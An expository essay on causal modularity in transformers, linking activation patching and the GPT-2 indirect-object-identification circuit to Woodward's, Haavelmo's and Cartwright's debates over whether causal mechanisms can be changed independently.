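# Modularity of causal roles in neural networks: does a component keep its role when other components are changed?

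## Interventions, causal models and the parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that produce their output by combining the work of many small parts. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how those parts produce a model's behaviour. A typical explanation identifies the parts behind one behaviour and assigns each a role. Such an explanation works best if each part keeps its role when other parts change, which is not guaranteed in a trained network.

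Suppose a model has to complete a sentence with one of two names. One of its attention heads, a unit that moves information from one word to another, adds 0.5 to the score of the right name relative to the wrong one. An experimenter then changes a different head. If the first head still adds 0.5, the figure describes the head itself. If its contribution changes to 0.9 or 0.1, the original figure described the head in only one state of the network, and adding up such figures will not predict what happens when several heads change at once. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that interpretability research has so far tacitly assumed that components allow a modular explanation.

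The issue has a longer history in philosophy of science. The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation treats a causal claim as a claim about what would happen if someone changed the cause. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, state its core idea as the condition that *X* is a direct cause of *Y* if and only if some possible intervention on *X* would change *Y*, or the probabilities of *Y*'s values, while every other variable stays fixed. To explain a mechanism, an investigator then alters its parts separately to learn what each contributes. This presupposes that altering one part leaves the others working as before, a condition that philosophers call modularity or autonomy.

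### Setting a variable from outside

An intervention sets one variable of a system from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. The standard tool for reasoning about interventions is the structural causal model, which consists of variables and equations. Each endogenous variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes, while exogenous variables get their values from outside the model.

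A stock example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, needs only three variables. Let *Z* be 1 when atmospheric pressure is low, *X* be 1 when a barometer reads "low", and *Y* be 1 when there is a storm. Pressure drives both of the others, so in a simplified version without chance errors the equations are

*X* = *Z*
*Y* = *Z*

When no one intervenes, a low barometer reading and a storm always occur together. Suppose an experimenter turns the barometer's needle to "low" by hand. In the model, this replaces the equation *X* = *Z* with *X* = 1. The equation for the storm is unchanged, so *Y* still follows the pressure and moving the needle does not affect the weather. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this intervention as do(*X* = 1), which distinguishes setting *X* to 1 from observing that *X* is 1. If pressure is low on one day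 in five, the probability of a storm is 1 given that the barometer reads "low", but 0.2 given do(*X* = 1). Setting the pressure itself, do(*Z* = 1), would cause both the low reading and the storm.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines an intervention on a variable as one that overrides the normal equation for that variable and leaves the remaining equations unchanged. Woodward adds that an intervention must affect the outcome only through the variable it changes. For example, a doctor who gives patients a useless drug may still help them through the placebo effect, and an experimenter would then wrongly credit the drug.

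The causal effect on *Y* of changing *X* from *x*′ to *x* is the value of *Y* under do(*X* = *x*) minus its value under do(*X* = *x*′). In a linear system such as *Y* = *aX* + *U*, a change of one unit in *X* always changes *Y* by *a*. In a nonlinear system the change can depend on the values of the other causes, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defines the effect relative to a set of background circumstances. A head's effect of 0.5 is likewise a difference between two settings of the head, with the rest of the network as the background.

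### A forward pass as a causal model

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes how to treat a transformer as a structural causal model. The prompt is the exogenous variable. The endogenous variables are the output and the activations, which are all the numbers the network computes between prompt and output. The equations are the network's operations, with the trained weights as constants. A forward pass, one run from prompt to output, solves these equations in order. To intervene, the experimenter overwrites an activation partway through the pass and continues the computation from there. The causal graph has no loops because later layers never feed earlier ones and the activations at one position in the text never depend on later words.

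This claim concerns the network as a physical computation. It does not imply that the network reasons about causes or has learned a causal model of the world, as McGrath and colleagues point out. The claim also fits the origin of the field's name. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic" to causal mechanisms, which are functions that turn some variables of a model into others.

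A transformer is easier to experiment on than the weather or a brain because the experimenter knows every equation exactly, can set any variable to any value, and does not have to account for placebo effects. But Millière and Buckner warn that a complete description of a language model as one giant composite function would be useless for explaining what it does in a specific context. Researchers therefore look for larger parts whose roles a person can describe.

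The parts in question are the following. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at its position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and adds a result back. In the notation of McGrath and colleagues, the stream after layer *l* is

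*z*ₗ = *z*ₗ₋₁ + *a*ₗ + *m*ₗ

where *a* is the output of the attention layer and *m* the output of the MLP layer.

An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head forms a query vector and compares it with the key vectors from that position and every earlier one. The head gives more weight to positions whose keys match the query better, and the weights sum to one. It then takes a weighted average of what it reads at those positions, transforms it, and adds the result to the stream at its own position. A head "attends to" a word when it gives that word's position a large weight. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time and passes the contents of the stream through a layer of nonlinear units called neurons.

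After the last layer, a normalization step rescales the final state of the stream to a standard size. The unembedding matrix then turns the result into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. To study a choice between two tokens, researchers usually track the logit difference, which is the correct token's logit minus the competing token's. Adding 0.5 to the logit difference multiplies the odds of the correct token against its competitor by about 1.65.

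Because every component adds to the same stream, a number like the 0.5 in the opening example is easy to compute. Each token has its own vector in the unembedding. The number is the dot product of the vector that the head writes at the last position with the difference between the right name's vector and the wrong name's. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by changes in this product, but does not assume that the products add up to the effect of an actual intervention, since the final normalization and the interactions further downstream can be nonlinear. Elhage and colleagues call attention heads "independent and additive", which is accurate within one layer, where the heads run in parallel and their outputs are summed. However, a head in the tenth layer reads a stream that already contains everything the heads in the first nine layers have written.

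### Ablation, activation patching and circuits

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something that lacks the information of interest, and no replacement is neutral. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a component's average output as a constant. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. It removes only what varies across the set, so the choice of set matters a good deal. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another prompt, so the result depends on which prompt is drawn. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternatives and found substantial variance between them.

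In activation patching, the experimenter chooses the second prompt according to which parts of the model they want to find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the procedure with factual recall. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved one. They measure how far the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" move, and repeat this for each layer. Because the two prompts share their grammar and subject matter but name different landmarks, the experiment picks out parts that handle the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead pick out parts that handle the language of the prompt.

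Patching can run in two directions, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising and denoising. Noising inserts an activation from a corrupted prompt into a run on the normal, "clean" prompt to find what breaks the behaviour. Denoising inserts a clean activation into a corrupted run to find what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric and can pick out different components. Both tend to keep the network closer to states it reaches in ordinary use than zero or mean ablation does.

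Researchers use these tools to find circuits. They represent the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subset of this graph proposed to explain one behaviour. To run a circuit on its own, Wang and colleagues ablate every node outside it and record the resulting logits.

### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-studied example comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, which is tiny by present standards. According to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, its circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) remains the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model and the most common benchmark for methods that locate components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) covers models of up to nine billion parameters but still takes its head labels for GPT-2 small from Wang and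 colleagues.

The task is to supply the next word of a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the competing answer is "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the competing name 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. For mean ablation, they averaged activations over sentences with three unrelated names, none repeated, and did so within each template to keep the grammar intact.

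One simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, looking at each step for the heads that fed into those already found. They identified 26 heads, in seven classes, that carry out roughly this procedure. The table lists each head by layer and number, both counted from zero. Positions refer to the example sentence.

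| Class | Heads | Writes at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" |
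| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies from head to head |

At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and output its position, which also marks the name as a repeat. Previous-token heads and induction heads produce the same signal by a second route. At "went", previous-token heads store the information that the preceding word was "John". At the second "John", induction heads match the current word against that information and so attend to "went". In other settings, induction heads continue repeated sequences by raising the score of B after A B … A. In this circuit, their output serves as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues conclude that a component's usual function does not always fully describe what it does.

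At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pick up this signal and add it to the stream, where it enters the queries of the name movers and turns their attention away from "John". The signal carries both the identity of the repeated name (the token signal) and the position of its first occurrence (the position signal). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in S-inhibition outputs from prompts that altered one or both. The resulting logit difference is approximately 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the token signal, so position matters more. The average error of this fit is 7% of the normal logit difference. Each signal counts as +1 when intact and −1 when inverted, and the token signal counts as 0 when the name is a random one.

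Name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the output. Their attention to the right name averages 0.59. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues simulated full attention to a single name and looked at which tokens each head's output favoured. For all three name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Negative name movers also attend to the right name, but they lower its score. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging prevents large losses when the model is wrong.

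Some of these roles have weaker support than others. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have diffuse attention and fit their classes only loosely, and Wang and colleagues did not have time for some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads. They also included only attention heads in the circuit and let the MLP layers and normalization steps run as usual. The backup name movers are the most mixed class. In the intact network, four of them behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two attend mostly to "John". They share a label because they contribute little in the intact network and more once the name movers are ablated.

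## What the modularity condition says

Economists worked with a version of this condition long before philosophers of science took it up. In 1938 the economist Ragnar Frisch wrote a memorandum on Jan Tinbergen's statistical models of the business cycle. It was printed in a 1995 collection as *Autonomy of Economic Relations*. Frisch thought highly of the models but denied that they tested any theory, because Tinbergen more or less assumed that curves fitted to data are the same kind of thing as a theory's relations.

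Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, took the term "autonomy" from Frisch and explained it with a car. A driver on a flat, dry road can measure how the car's top speed depends on the position of the gas pedal. The measured relation may be accurate, and good enough for holding a given speed, but it can stop being true when any working part of the car changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics are highly autonomous because they describe how some parts work whatever happens in the others. Haavelmo counts a relation as more autonomous if it holds in a larger share of the structures the economy might have in practice. A relation derived by combining others, which Haavelmo calls confluent, is never more autonomous than the relations it comes from.

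One of Haavelmo's examples shows why this matters for policy. In a simplified economy, prices rise when the banks' interest rate is below a certain "normal" rate, at which saving equals borrowing, and fall when it is above. Suppose the banks also have a habit: when they lend more than they take in as savings, they start raising their rate. Prices and the interest rate then both rise at speeds proportional to the excess lending, and the data fit the equation

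speed of price rise = (*k*/*c*) × speed of interest rate rise

where *k* describes how strongly prices respond to excess lending and *c* how strongly the banks do. A government that took this for a causal law would try to stop inflation by cutting interest rates and would make it worse. The equation holds only as long as the banks keep their habit. Haavelmo points out that its form does not reveal this. Two equations of exactly the same form can differ in autonomy, and telling them apart takes knowledge of the economy, or assumptions about it.

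### Equations that fit the same data

The same problem arises with only three variables. Suppose that *X* comes from outside and the system works by the equations

*Y* = 2*X*
*Z* = *X* + 3*Y*

Substituting the first equation into the second gives *Z* = 7*X*. As long as no one disturbs the system, *X* = 1 goes with *Y* = 2 and *Z* = 7, *X* = 2 goes with *Y* = 4 and *Z* = 14, and both equations for *Z* are true. Every equation of the form *Z* = (7 − 2*c*)*X* + *cY* is also true, for any value of *c*, so we can't tell which is right from data on the undisturbed system, however much we collect.

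Now an experimenter sets *Y* to 0 and leaves *X* at 1. This replaces the equation *Y* = 2*X* with *Y* = 0. *Z* becomes 1, as *Z* = *X* + 3*Y* predicts, whereas *Z* = 7*X* predicts 7. The general form predicts 7 − 2*c*, which is correct only if *c* is 3, so one intervention is enough to identify the right equation in this family.

*Z* = 7*X* fails the modularity condition because its coefficient depends on the equation for *Y*. The 7 is 1 + 3 × 2, where the 2 comes from *Y* = 2*X*. If that equation changed to *Y* = 5*X*, the 7 would become 16, while the 1 and the 3 in *Z* = *X* + 3*Y* would stay the same. *Z* = 7*X* is a confluent relation in Haavelmo's sense. It still correctly predicts the result of any intervention on *X* alone. For example, setting *X* to 5 makes *Z* 35.

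In the general case, Haavelmo describes a system of equations that is solved so that each variable depends only on quantities given from outside. If someone then replaces one of the original equations, the solved equations will in general all change, but the other original equations still hold "by definition", because Haavelmo is considering a change that leaves them alone. Whether an actual economy permits such a change is a separate question of fact.

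The economist Herbert Simon met the same difficulty in defining causal order. He took the order from the sequence in which the equations can be solved. In the example, *X* comes first, then *Y*, then *Z*. But if *Z* = 7*X* replaces *Z* = *X* + 3*Y*, then *Y* and *Z* each follow directly from *X*, and neither precedes the other. Something besides algebra therefore has to determine which equations belong in the system. According to *Herbert Simon's Causality*, an essay on Simon's papers of 1952 and 1953, Simon identified causal structure through intervention and invariance. In *Modularity*, Cartwright (2001), who thinks modularity generally fails, reads Simon's definition as requiring that each factor can vary separately.

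*Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (Pearl, 2014) traces the modern treatment of interventions to a 1943 paper by Haavelmo. In that paper, a government adjusts its spending to keep national income fixed. Haavelmo models this policy by modifying the equation for income and keeping the equations for consumption and investment. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold simplified the procedure to "wiping out" the equation of the controlled variable, and this became the do-operator. Pearl's causal models assume autonomy, meaning that each equation represents a mechanism that works the same way when others are replaced.

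### Four versions of the condition

The literature contains several easily confused versions of modularity. To compare them, suppose each variable *V* has an equation *V* = *f*(direct causes of *V*, *U*), where *U* stands for outside influences on *V*. The names in the table are only labels for this comparison.

| Version | What stays the same | Under which changes |
|---|---|---|
| Equation invariance | The equation for *V* | Any intervention on variables other than *V* |
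| Separate changeability | All equations except the one for *V* | At least one possible change to the equation for *V* |
| Probabilistic modularity | The probability of *V* given its direct causes | Any intervention on variables other than *V* |
| Independence of parts | The generalizations governing the other parts | At least one possible change in how one part behaves |

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, combines two requirements. The first, "functional form invariance", is that an equation continues to hold under some range of interventions on the variables on its right-hand side. The second, "coefficient invariance", is that one can change each coefficient without changing the others. The equation *Z* = 7*X* meets the first requirement, because only *X* appears on its right-hand side, but fails the second.

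The probabilistic version suits systems with an element of chance. It requires that P(*v* | direct causes) be the same with and without the intervention do(*w*), for any set of variables *W* that does not include *V*. *Assumptions for Causal Inference*, a chapter of the textbook *Elements of Causal Inference*, gives an example in which a change in the distribution of cities' altitudes, p(*a*), need not change how temperature depends on altitude, p(*t*|*a*).

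*What Is a Mechanism?* (Woodward 2002) requires a mechanism to have organized parts, each governed by a generalization that holds under interventions. It must be possible to change each generalization independently, and the description must show how the overall output would vary as a result. For example, when a block slides down an inclined plane, gravity pulls it along the slope with a force of *mg* sin φ, and friction resists with a force of μ*N*, where *N* is the force between block and plane. Greasing the plane changes μ but not the formula for the pull of gravity. Moving the apparatus to a weaker gravitational field changes both the pull and *N*, but friction is still μ times *N*.

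Woodward's biological example is the set of genes that lets the bacterium *E. coli* digest lactose. According to François Jacob and Jacques Monod, a regulatory gene makes a protein that blocks the genes for the digestive enzymes, and a product of lactose disables that protein. If the parts are independent, a mutation that stops the cell from making the blocking protein should leave the enzyme genes working as before. Cells with this mutation do make the enzymes at full level, with or without lactose. If lactose instead switched the enzyme genes on directly, the mutant cells should not make the enzymes without lactose.

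### How the versions relate

Setting a variable to a constant is one way of changing its equation, so equation invariance would follow if every possible change to one equation left the others alone. Separate changeability is weaker, since it requires only that at least one change that leaves the others alone is possible. Woodward's definition of an intervention brings the two conditions closer, because an action counts as an intervention on *X* only if it does not alter the relation between *Y* and its other causes. Part of equation invariance is therefore true by definition, and much of the factual content lies in the claim that interventions in this strict sense are possible for every variable.

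The reverse inference fails too. Suppose two scales side by side each show the mass on them multiplied by the strength of gravity. Pushing the needle of one scale does not affect how the other works, so equation invariance holds. But gravity is a coefficient in both equations, so a change in gravity alters both.

Equation invariance implies the probabilistic version if the outside influences on different variables are independent of one another. Otherwise it may not. Suppose *Y* = *X* + *U*, and *X* equals *U* when no one intervenes. Then, without intervention, *Y* is always 2 when *X* is 1. If an experimenter sets *X* to 1, the equation still holds, but *Y* can take other values because *U* no longer has to be 1. The probabilistic version does not imply equation invariance either. If *Y* records the toss of a fair coin and an intervention elsewhere swapped the labels for heads and tails,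 the equation for *Y* would change, but all the probabilities would stay at one half.

Independence of parts is a weaker condition than being able to change every equation separately, provided each equation belongs to a single part, because several equations may describe one part and change together without affecting other parts. Independence of parts is close to a sense of autonomy that Wold attributes to the economist Tjalling Koopmans in a discussion printed in *Semaine d'étude sur le role de l'analyse econometrique*, where a relation is autonomous if one can take it out of one model and insert it in another. In Wold's account, Frisch's original notion was of a feature, such as a parameter, that stays the same when other things change.

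The versions also differ in what they apply to. Simon (1957), in *Models of Man*, presented causal order as a property of models, writing that the concepts refer to a system of equations and not to the world it describes. Woodward's condition on mechanisms also tests a representation. If changing one supposed part always changes the generalization for another, Woodward takes this as a sign that the investigator has divided the mechanism in the wrong places. The inclined plane shows that the description can matter. If one writes friction as μ*mg* cos φ instead of μ*N*, *g* appears in the formulas for both forces, and a change in gravity alters both.

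Hausman and Woodward go further and connect the condition to what causation is. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward takes a position in between and holds that a system of equations will be modular if it correctly and fully represents a causal structure. When a system fails the test, someone who holds only the claim about representation can look for better variables or different parts. For someone who holds the claim about causation, a system that no redescription can make modular is a counterexample, unless its relations turn out not to be causal.

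### Arguments for the condition

One argument for modularity is that it gives counterfactuals a definite meaning. Pearl defines the value *Z* would have had if *Y* had been 0 as the value of *Z* under do(*Y* = 0), with the outside influences held at their actual values. If setting *Y* could also change the equation for *Z*, this value would be undefined until someone specified how the equation changes. Woodward similarly argues that, at least for linear systems, interventions on every variable are well defined only if something like coefficient invariance holds.

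This is a good reason to want modular models, but it does not show that actual systems are modular. The economist Robert Lucas made a related point in 1976, when he attributed the failed predictions of large economic models to equations that changed when policy changed. Pearl replies that the question is wrongly posed in such cases. If a policy intended to raise *X* also has side effects, one should include them in the model and ask about the whole policy, do(*I*), instead of do(*X* = *x*). This preserves the formalism, but the modeller still has to find out what the side effects are.

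Another argument is that modularity separates causal equations from equations that are merely correct. Woodward takes an example from the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan in which two variables influence each other and each also has a cause of its own:

*X*₃ = *b*₃₁*X*₁ + *b*₃₄*X*₄ + *U*
*X*₄ = *b*₄₂*X*₂ + *b*₄₃*X*₃ + *V*

Solving these equations expresses *X*₃ and *X*₄ in terms of *X*₁ and *X*₂. The solved system implies the same statistical relationships, but in it *X*₃ does not affect *X*₄. Let *b*₃₁ and *b*₄₂ be 1, and *b*₃₄ and *b*₄₃ be 0.5. In the solved system, the coefficients of *X*₁ and *X*₂ are then 1.33 and 0.67 for *X*₃, and 0.67 and 1.33 for *X*₄. Cutting the influence of *X*₄ on *X*₃ changes one coefficient in the original system but all four in the solved one, to 1 and 0 for *X*₃, and 0.5 and 1 for *X*₄. If the solved system were the true causal structure, changing one of its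 coefficients would change several in the original system. Woodward concludes that among models that fit the same observations, at most one can satisfy both of his invariance requirements, which leaves open that none does.

A third argument concerns the causal Markov condition, which underlies many methods for inferring causes from statistics. It states that each variable, given its direct causes, is probabilistically independent of every variable that is not one of its effects. In the barometer example, once we know the atmospheric pressure, the barometer reading gives no further information about whether a storm will occur. A closely related principle due to Hans Reichenbach, as formulated by the philosopher David Papineau, states that if two quantities remain correlated given the values of some set of other quantities, they must have a causal link that does not run through that set.

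Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, argue that anyone who thinks causes are means of manipulating their effects is already committed to the causal Markov condition. In rough outline, their argument considers two variables, neither of which causes the other. If the first still varies when its direct causes are held fixed, something outside the model must be moving it, much as an intervention would. By modularity, moving the first variable does not change the relation that governs the second, and the second does not depend on the first. The remaining variation in the first should therefore be unrelated to the second.

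Hausman and Woodward acknowledged in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004) that Cartwright's criticism had exposed gaps in the argument, and they reconstructed it. In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), they added that violations of the Markov condition would conflict with the common expectation that correlations do not arise spontaneously.

The philosopher Daniel Steel finds that both the original argument and the reconstruction prove something substantially weaker than the Markov condition. He also argues that the reasoning is invalid, and traces this to two features of the modularity premise. The premise concerns variables in pairs, and its interventions break the arrows into the variable they set. Independence in pairs does not guarantee independence overall. When two fair coins are tossed separately, for example, the result of the first, the result of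 the second and whether they match are independent in pairs, but any two of them determine the third. An intervention that cuts a variable off from its usual causes also differs from leftover variation in an undisturbed system. Steel accepts that a reformulated premise makes the argument valid, but doubts that the result offers much new insight into the basis of the Markov condition. Because the argument runs from modularity to the Markov condition, even a valid version would support modularity only indirectly, giving a reason to accept it only to someone who already accepts the Markov condition and wants an explanation for it.

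### Ideas that resemble modularity

Invariance of a single relation is a weaker property than modularity, which requires each of several relations to hold when someone changes the others. *Z* = 7*X* holds under every intervention on *X*, so it gives correct predictions about what changing *X* will do. Woodward also allows an invariant relation to have a limited range. For example, the effect of fertilizer on a plant's height may be stable for modest amounts of fertilizer but break down at 1000 °C.

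Modularity allows causes to interact. If *Z* = *XY*, raising *X* by 1 raises *Z* by 10 when *Y* is 10 and has no effect when *Y* is 0. The effect of *X* depends on *Y*, but the same equation holds in both cases. Woodward explicitly allows that nonlinear relations can be invariant and explanatory. So a change in an attention head's contribution is not, by itself, evidence that any of the network's equations has changed.

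Sparse connectivity, where each variable has few direct causes, is also distinct from modularity. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) lists sparse interactions among the properties that make the human environment easier to learn about. In the three-variable example, the wrong model (*Y* = 2*X* and *Z* = 7*X*) needs only two arrows, while the modular system needs three. A system in which every variable depends on all earlier ones can still be modular.

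Finally, psychologists and philosophers of mind use "module" in a sense made famous by Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Fodor's modules are specialized systems, such as those for vision or language, that work quickly and automatically and have little access to information elsewhere in the mind. The modularity condition requires only that changing one part not change how another responds to its inputs, however much information passes between them. Some psychologists use a criterion close to Woodward's and count two processes as distinct modules only if they are "separately modifiable". Woodward doubts that much of psychology meets this standard, because psychologists who propose separate mental mechanisms rarely offer convincing evidence that the mechanisms could be changed independently.

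## Cartwright's case against modularity, and the replies

Cartwright accepts that some causal systems are modular but denies that all of them are. She is known for the view that scientific laws and methods usually hold only locally, and her 2001 paper extends that view to causation. She argues that if every causal system were modular, every effect would have a cause of its own, but some ordinary machines contain effects that don't. Since those machines plainly involve causation, she concludes that causation does not require modularity. The rest of the paper criticizes the reasons for thinking that it does.

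### A separate cause for every effect

Cartwright traces modularity to the idea that each effect in a system can take any value in its range, whatever values the other effects take. This could be true in two ways. First, for each effect, there could be an alternative system with all the same laws, except that the law for this effect fixes its value. This is close to separate changeability, described in the previous section. Second, each effect could have a cause within the existing system that can move it to any value and that influences other things only through that effect.

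Cartwright sees no reason why the alternative laws should always be possible. In her view, laws result from stable arrangements of parts, and nothing guarantees that a suitable alternative arrangement exists. But her main target is the claim about separate causes, and she restricts the discussion to linear systems without chance. There the claim amounts to what she calls epistemic convenience. For example, consider the three-variable system from the previous section with an extra term in each equation:

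*X* = *U*₁
*Y* = 2*X* + *U*₂
*Z* = *X* + 3*Y* + *U*₃

The system is epistemically convenient if the *U*s are statistically independent, can take any combination of values, and are not always zero. To measure the effect of *Y* on *Z*, an experimenter raises *U*₂ by 1 and keeps *U*₁ and *U*₃ fixed. *Y* rises by 1 and *Z* by 3. If *U*₂ were always zero, *Y* would have no cause of its own, and an experimenter who could only change *X* would see *Z* rise by 7 but could not tell how much of that came through *Y*.

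### The toaster and the bomb

In Cartwright's toaster, heat expands a sensor until it closes a circuit. Current then flows through a solenoid, a coil that acts as a magnet, which attracts a catch and releases a lever. The moving lever pushes the toast rack open and also breaks the circuit. The lever causes the rack to move, but the two are bolted together, so in an intact toaster the rack has to move exactly as the lever does, and nothing moves the rack alone.

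According to Cartwright, Hausman's defence is that people usually name only part of a cause. A complete cause also includes helping factors and the absence of disturbances, and two effects of one lever are unlikely to share all of these. For example, a crumb might jam the rack without affecting the circuit. Cartwright answers that disturbances often destroy the relation between cause and effect. Epistemic convenience requires a factor that adds to or subtracts from the lever's influence so that the rack can take any position, and a jam does not do this.

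The obvious helping factor is the bolting. Cartwright denies that it is one of the causes at work in the toaster, because it is part of the design and so part of the reason why the lever moves the rack at all. Even if it were a cause, it would have to vary independently of similar factors, such as the location of the trip plate that the sensor touches. It does not vary among toasters that match the design. Some of the toasters that a factory produces will have loose bolts, but it is an open question whether such faults occur independently of one another.

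Woodward gives a shorter answer in *Invariance, Modularity, and All That*, a chapter in *Nancy Cartwright's Philosophy of Science* (eds. Hartmann, Hoefer and Bovens, 2008). He argues that anyone can unbolt or saw off the rack and then move it without the lever, and that it is irrelevant whether the result still counts as a toaster of that design. He adds that a rigid lever and rack would also move together if someone bolted them into a different machine, and that engineers rely on such parts behaving the same way in different machines.

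This answer is right about separate changeability, because removing the bolts changes the law for the rack without changing the lever's effect on the circuit. Cartwright's point about epistemic convenience still holds, because the rack of an intact toaster has no cause of its own, but Woodward needs only separate changeability here.

Cartwright also argues that if every effect had to have its own adjustable cause, no one could build a bomb that cannot be defused. She imagines another device that works only in a vacuum and is sealed so that no one can reach one step of the process without affecting all of them. A defender of universal modularity would have to say that such devices are impossible or deny that the steps inside cause one another, even when each transfers energy to the next.

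Woodward avoids this choice by using a weak sense of "possible". An intervention need not be feasible, or even physically possible, as long as the question of what it would do makes sense and has a definite answer. For example, we can calculate from Newtonian mechanics that the moon's tidal pull would fall to about an eighth if the moon were twice as far away, even if every physical process that could move the moon would also disturb the tides in some other way. But there is arguably no definite answer to what would happen if Julius Caesar commanded the United Nations forces in Korea. In this weak sense, the sealed device can be modular. Woodward concedes that his account leaves the relevant kind of possibility unclear. The weaker that kind of possibility is, the less an experimenter can learn from modularity about what they can actually do.

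### One shape behind several laws

Unbolting works on the toaster because the bolts serve only one of its causal relations. Cartwright, in *Causation*, a later paper, describes a machine in which one feature serves several. A carburettor mixes fuel with air on the way to an engine. Cartwright represents part of its operation with four laws, given here in slightly simplified notation:

fuel in chamber = *f*(airflow; α) × pumped fuel + α′ × fuel leaving the emulsion tube
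airflow = *g*(air pressure in chamber; β)
fuel leaving the emulsion tube = *h*(fuel in the tube, air pressure in chamber; γ)
air pressure in chamber = *j*(suction of the pistons, throttle setting; σ)

All five parameters, α, α′, β, γ and σ, depend on the geometry of the chamber. Cartwright argues that to change one law, an engineer has to redesign the carburettor, which changes the other laws too. Engineers design carburettors this way on purpose, because a single shape that secures several causal relations saves space and material. But the shared shape also makes the effects of changes hard to predict. For example, someone might widen the venturi, the narrow passage the air flows through, to let more fuel into the engine. This would probably backfire, because it also changes the pressure drop that sucks fuel out of the nozzle.

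Hausman claims that two effects are unlikely to share all their causes. Cartwright finds this plausible for one-off events but not for systems whose repeatable behaviour depends on a single underlying structure, so the claim is weaker here.

The carburettor is a good counterexample to the claim that each coefficient in a causal system can change without the others. It is less effective against equation invariance, because a mechanic could use an external pump to set the airflow without reshaping the chamber, and the law for the fuel in the chamber could still hold. The two scales in the previous section are similar.

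A modeller could also treat the chamber's shape as a variable, with an arrow to each quantity it affects. The enlarged equations would stay the same when the shape changed. Cartwright could object, as she did about the bolts, that the shape explains why the laws hold and is not one of the causes that the laws relate. But in her 2001 paper she also holds that whether a factor counts as a cause depends on what we need the causal judgement for. For an engineer choosing between shapes, it makes sense to count the shape as a cause.

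### Three diagnoses

Cartwright suggests three reasons why people believe in universal modularity. One, which she credits to the philosopher Arthur Fine, is that they confuse a convenient test for causation with what makes a causal claim true. She adds that even someone who wanted to define causation by a test would have no reason to prefer this test.

Suppose that one unit of *U* raises *X* by *b*, one unit of *X* raises *Y* by *c*, and *U* also raises *Y* by *d* through other routes. One unit of *U* then raises *Y* by *bc* + *d*. If an experimenter raises *U* by one unit and finds that *X* rises by 2 and *Y* by 10, they know that 2*c* + *d* = 10. In an epistemically convenient system, they can choose a *U* for which *d* is 0, so *c* is 5. If *d* is 4, *c* is 3. The experimenter has to know *d* to find *c*, but *d* doesn't have to be 0. Sometimes they can measure *d* by blocking the route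 through *X*.

Clinical trials deal with the placebo effect in a similar way. Researchers usually give the control group a treatment that looks the same, so that the psychological effects balance out, rather than look for a way to give the drug without any psychological effect. Woodward agrees that this works, but thinks it works because it lets researchers infer what the drug would do if they could change the drug alone. For the same reason, the method can fail if a drug helps only patients who believe they have received it, because researchers will then credit the drug with an effect that depends on both the drug and the belief.

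Woodward also rejects the comparison with operationalism, the doctrine that a concept means no more than a procedure for measuring it. He discusses the neurobiologist Karl Lashley, who wanted to know whether the primary visual cortex helps rats blinded at birth to run mazes. Lashley could not destroy this area without damaging adjacent ones, so he destroyed it in several groups of rats, damaging different neighbouring areas in each. Every group got worse at the maze, which makes it unlikely that the neighbouring areas alone were responsible. Woodward thinks Lashley was trying to infer the result of an intervention that he could not perform.

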